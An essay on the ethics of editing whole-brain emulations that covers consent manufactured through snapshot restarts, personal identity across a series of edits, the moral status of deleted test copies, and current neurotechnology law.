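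Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so at the end they still claim to see colours and feel pain. Consciousness could have done one of three things along the way:

- It vanished at a single replacement. One neuron, or part of one, then made the difference between a full mental life and none.
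- It faded. Somewhere in the middle the person saw only in black and white, perhaps, while sincerely believing that nothing had changed.
- It stayed.

Chalmers finds the last by far the most plausible. A biological theorist can reply that the devices copy the circuits that produce the person's reports, so the reports would continue even if the experience didn't. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, as Chalmers accepts, but a simulated computer does compute. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is like wetness or like computation.

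His argument also covers only perfect replacements, and the first emulations will be much cruder. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says no theory of consciousness is complete enough for us to trust a measurement of it. Even a measure that worked on human brains might fail on machines.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat emulated animals. He argues that we should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge). He writes that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*).

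This rule is fairly permissive for animals, since laboratories already do painful things to mice with official approval, but it is very strict for people. An ethics committee would have to treat each altered copy as a human subject, and no committee would let a laboratory alter 1,000 people's brains at random to see who did best.

Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, which would leave out pain signals without the side effects that drugs have in a living brain. Bradley and Saad doubt that switching off pain entirely would be harmless, because it would probably impair the emulation's ability to function. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing. A virtual body need not suffer injuries, but the emulation would still lack a signal its brain normally learns from.

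Pain is also only one way to suffer. MacSurfer reports that Sandberg's concerns include damaged emulations and extremely monotonous surroundings. Fear, grief and confusion would be harder to switch off than pain. Bradley and Saad add that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. An editor could stop an emulation from complaining without removing its pain. An independent inspector with full access might detect this by checking whether the activity that used to accompany the complaints was still there.

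### Why an edited person's approval proves little

Suppose an employer edits an emulation to be more loyal, and afterwards the emulation says it is glad. It would say this if the edit had been good for it. It would probably also say this if the edit had been bad for it, because a loyal worker approves of loyalty. The value of its approval as evidence depends on the ratio between these two chances:

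$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approves})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approves})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{approves}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approves}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose an edit has an even chance of being good. If the edited emulation would approve of 99% of good edits and 97% of bad ones, its approval raises that chance to 50.5%. If an unedited copy that had watched the results would approve of 80% of good edits and 30% of bad ones, its approval raises the chance to 73%. These numbers are invented, but any edit that affects the emulation's standards of judgement will bring its approval rates for good and bad edits closer together.

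Doctors have already faced a version of this problem. In a Dutch case published in 2004, deep brain stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and medication did not help. He was not competent to decide about his treatment with the stimulation on, so his doctors switched it off before asking him to choose. He chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

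Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, warn that people may misjudge a change to their motives and then refuse to reverse it, because the new motives protect themselves. One safeguard they suggest is to let an earlier saved state observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. In practice this might work as follows:

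1. Before the edit, the emulation records what the edit is for and what would count as failure.
2. Someone other than the editor keeps a snapshot.
3. The edited copy lives through an agreed trial period.
4. A copy started from the snapshot questions the edited one, examines the records and decides.

The veto is more serious than it looks, because once the edited copy has lived for a year, going back to the snapshot ends the life of someone who may have new friends and strongly want to continue. The judge also has an interest in the outcome, since a veto might let it take back its old life. A trial of a few days would reduce both problems but miss slow effects on character. Both copies could instead go on living, but that would cost twice as much and leave two people with a claim to the same bank account.

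Getting consent before an edit avoids some of these problems, but only if someone is able to give it. Bradley and Saad describe a fictional emulation, Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers then adjust her by trial and error until she thinks coherently and has the desires they intend. She can't consent to this process because she doesn't have the ability to consent until it gives her one. An emulation of a single volunteer doesn't have this difficulty, because the volunteer can agree to particular edits before the scan.

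A volunteer can't agree to effects that nobody can describe. A researcher could accurately say that an edit will make one area slightly more excitable, but the volunteer would learn almost nothing about how it would affect them. Participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, but an edit might remove the volunteer's wish to withdraw. The agreement could give the volunteer's unedited copy the right to withdraw on the edited copy's behalf.

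Snapshots also make it easy to manufacture consent without editing anything. Suppose an emulation has a 1% chance of agreeing each time someone asks, depending on its mood and the wording. The owner restores the snapshot after each refusal and tries again. After 300 attempts the chance of at least one yes is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

and the copy that said yes remembers only one request. Bostrom and Shulman describe a worse version, in which someone experiments on copies to find a psychological weakness and then uses it against every other copy of the same person. Consent from an emulation would therefore mean little without a complete record of how many times it had been started and what people had said to it.

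Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider whether designing a new mind's preferences so that it consents is wrong in itself. They give two reasons why this might be more acceptable than doing it to a child. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no default to respect. A designed mind might also lack hidden inclinations that conflict with the added preferences. Neither reason applies to an emulation of a particular person, because the person's original preferences are the default and their other inclinations remain after the edit. For example, an emulation edited to enjoy overtime may still miss her children while she works.

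### When a series of edits ends a person

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival can be a matter of degree. He distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness is the number of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Each stage has many direct links with the next, but the first and last may have hardly any.

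Suppose each edit breaks 1% of a mind's remaining psychological links to the original. After $n$ edits, the share of those links left is $0.99^n$, which falls below half at the 69th edit and to about 13% at the 200th. Continuity still holds throughout, because each version keeps 99% of its links with the one before. Parfit would say that once we know these facts, asking whether the 200th version is really the same person adds nothing. He would also say that the original has less reason to care about that version's future than about its own next week.

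Ordinary life changes people in much the same way, but more slowly. A woman of 60 has few direct links with herself at six, yet nobody thinks the girl was killed. Chalmers finds it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete redesign of their mind, if it happens one component at a time with enough continuity at each stage. That seems right for slow changes the person has time to absorb, but it is less reassuring for 200 edits chosen by somebody else and made in nine months.

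Counting links also treats them as equally important, and most people don't. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed people who cared for relatives with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character made the patient seem like a different person far more than memory loss did. By that standard, one edit to an emulation's honesty could matter more than deleting a year of its memories, and removing a fear of dogs would hardly matter.

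Other philosophers think identity is all or nothing. Richard Swinburne, who believes that people have souls, argues that a future person either is me or isn't, however much of my memory or brain that person has. If so, counting links can't establish whether an edited emulation is still the same person. It might survive all 200 edits or end at the 70th, and no test would show which. Someone who takes this view seriously should treat every large edit as an unknown risk of death and want as few as possible.

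Chalmers explains why a sharp boundary is awkward. If changing 1% of a brain can end a person, we can divide that 1% into smaller steps until we reach a single neuron whose death ends the person. Neurons die every day, so people might be dying without anyone noticing. Anyone who thinks identity is all-or-nothing has to accept that such a boundary could exist, or hold that the person doesn't depend on the neurons at all.

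In 1970, Bernard Williams imagined someone telling you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that first they will remove your memories and change your character. Most people would still be frightened, perhaps even more so. Williams took this to suggest that a person isn't a bundle of memories and traits. The example matters for emulations even if he was wrong. An owner might edit an emulation that had refused some treatment, then claim that the one who refused no longer exists and that its successor never objected, but few people would accept that excuse if they were the ones being edited.

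Copies make the all-or-nothing view harder to apply. If an edited copy and an unedited one both run, they can't both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit answers that what matters in survival is preserved in both copies. On a closest-continuer theory, which Chalmers also describes, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The edited copy would then be the original person only until someone restarted the unedited snapshot, even though the restart did nothing to the edited copy.

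Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological one and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. Asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% called it survival and 31% death. An editor can allow for this disagreement fairly easily by keeping the original snapshot, so that if the edits did end the original person's life, that person could at least resume from before the edits.

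### What a test copy is owed

A trial-and-error search with 1,000 variants, each living for a day, creates 1,000 subjective days and ends with nearly all of the variants deleted. Trying every pair of changes to 360 cortical areas would create about 700 subjective years. In Bradley and Saad's story, which they say isn't a prediction, Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in incoherent states before her mind works properly, then about ten million more in tests. Those tests alone would cost around $700 trillion at 2026 prices. At the prices projected for 2048, they would cost about $340 billion, which would not be absurd for a large industry.

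Suffering is the simpler half of the problem. Deleting a variant that has spent a day in terror doesn't undo its suffering, even if no one remembers it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. On that view, an editor who replays a dog bite 1,000 times to find the right cells would cause 1,000 bites' worth of fear. Some philosophers think that identical runs would amount to a single experience, but that would excuse exact replays at most, because the variants in a search all differ.

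Many of the edited variants would be damaged. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that the first conscious machines would resemble severely impaired infants. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he says they would experience their own deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee. He would ban research aimed at artificial consciousness. A laboratory that rejected a ban could still test edits on small pieces of the model first, run each variant for seconds before running it for a day, and use software to stop any variant whose activity looked like severe distress. The software would have to detect distress in a brain whose normal patterns had just been changed.

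Whether deletion is wrong depends partly on the dispute about identity. Bradley and Saad treat each deleted Emma as a person who has died. They reject self-defence as an excuse because most of the deleted versions threatened nobody and the company created whatever danger there was. On Parfit's view, ending a lightly edited variant after an hour, while the snapshot survives, is closer to causing amnesia. Sedation before minor surgery often erases an hour of memory, and patients readily agree to it. Ending the variant after a year would destroy more that exists nowhere else.

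The amnesia comparison seems right for an hour, but only if the person agreed before the copying. The variant may also see things differently. Someone who agrees to 1,000 test copies probably imagines being the one who goes home afterwards, but 1,000 of the 1,001 people who remember agreeing won't be. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such minds would be psychologically mature but very young, and would have short lives when long ones were possible. If dying young is a serious loss, they would have an unusually strong claim to more time.

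Storing variants instead of deleting them would keep that possibility open. Storing 1,000 full snapshots at about $840,000 each per year would cost $840 million a year, more than running the search. The laboratory could instead store only the original snapshot, each edit, and the day's inputs and random numbers, which takes far less space. But reviving a variant from these records means running its day again, including whatever was wrong with it. Bradley and Saad also ask what would prevent someone from eventually destroying the backups, and nobody has a good answer if the archive has to outlast the company paying for it.

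A company that harms one copy of a mind while testing an edit can't make up for it by treating the chosen copy well. As Bradley and Saad argue, a gift to one person doesn't repair a wrong to another. The copy that suffered gets nothing, even if the copies are nearly the same person, as a follower of Derek Parfit might reply.

### Rights, owners and existing law

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Equal status needn't mean identical rules. If emulations could vote and also copy themselves, the richest candidate could win an election by buying computers to run more voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who make copies might have to share their vote with them. Editing adds to this problem because owners could mass-produce voters edited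 to support any cause. A critique on LessWrong, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, objects that the propositions apply human rights to a world they won't fit. That worry is fair for strange new minds, but less so for emulations, which begin as people with human interests.

Lawmakers developed existing protections for mental privacy and integrity in response to brain scanners and implants. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that legislation protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Two years later its Supreme Court relied on the amendment when it ordered Emotiv, which sells brain-wave headsets, to delete a former senator's data. The amendment would probably cover recordings from a living volunteer. But it protects people, whom Chile's civil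 code defines as individuals of the human species, so a court would have to interpret the text very broadly to cover a running emulation.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and require informed consent for the use of neural data. It covers tools that measure or alter the nervous system. That includes the scanner and the recording equipment but, on a natural reading, not an emulation run afterwards. The scan kills the volunteer, and European data protection law doesn't apply to the dead, although individual countries can add their own rules.

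An outsider who broke into a computer and altered an emulation would commit a crime in most countries, but the legal victim would be the computer's owner, who could legally make the same change.

Sandberg therefore proposed that emulated people own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, replies that ordinary, self-interested people would have to enforce such laws, and that agencies meant to protect children have a poor record. He prefers to let emulations pay competing protection agencies out of their earnings, or choose which country's laws they live under. Competition might well help an emulation that can leave, but an owner who can edit an emulation can also edit it to prefer the worst agency, and a test copy that exists for a day has no earnings. For animal emulations, which can't sign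 contracts, Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule might suit test copies better than his market would.

Someone would still have to find out what was happening inside a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that has full access to the machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the visit. No such inspector exists, so the first volunteers would need to rely on existing legal tools. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, and a court can appoint someone to enforce the terms. Before the scan, a volunteer might similarly give trustees the snapshot and the hardware, with written instructions about which edits to allow.
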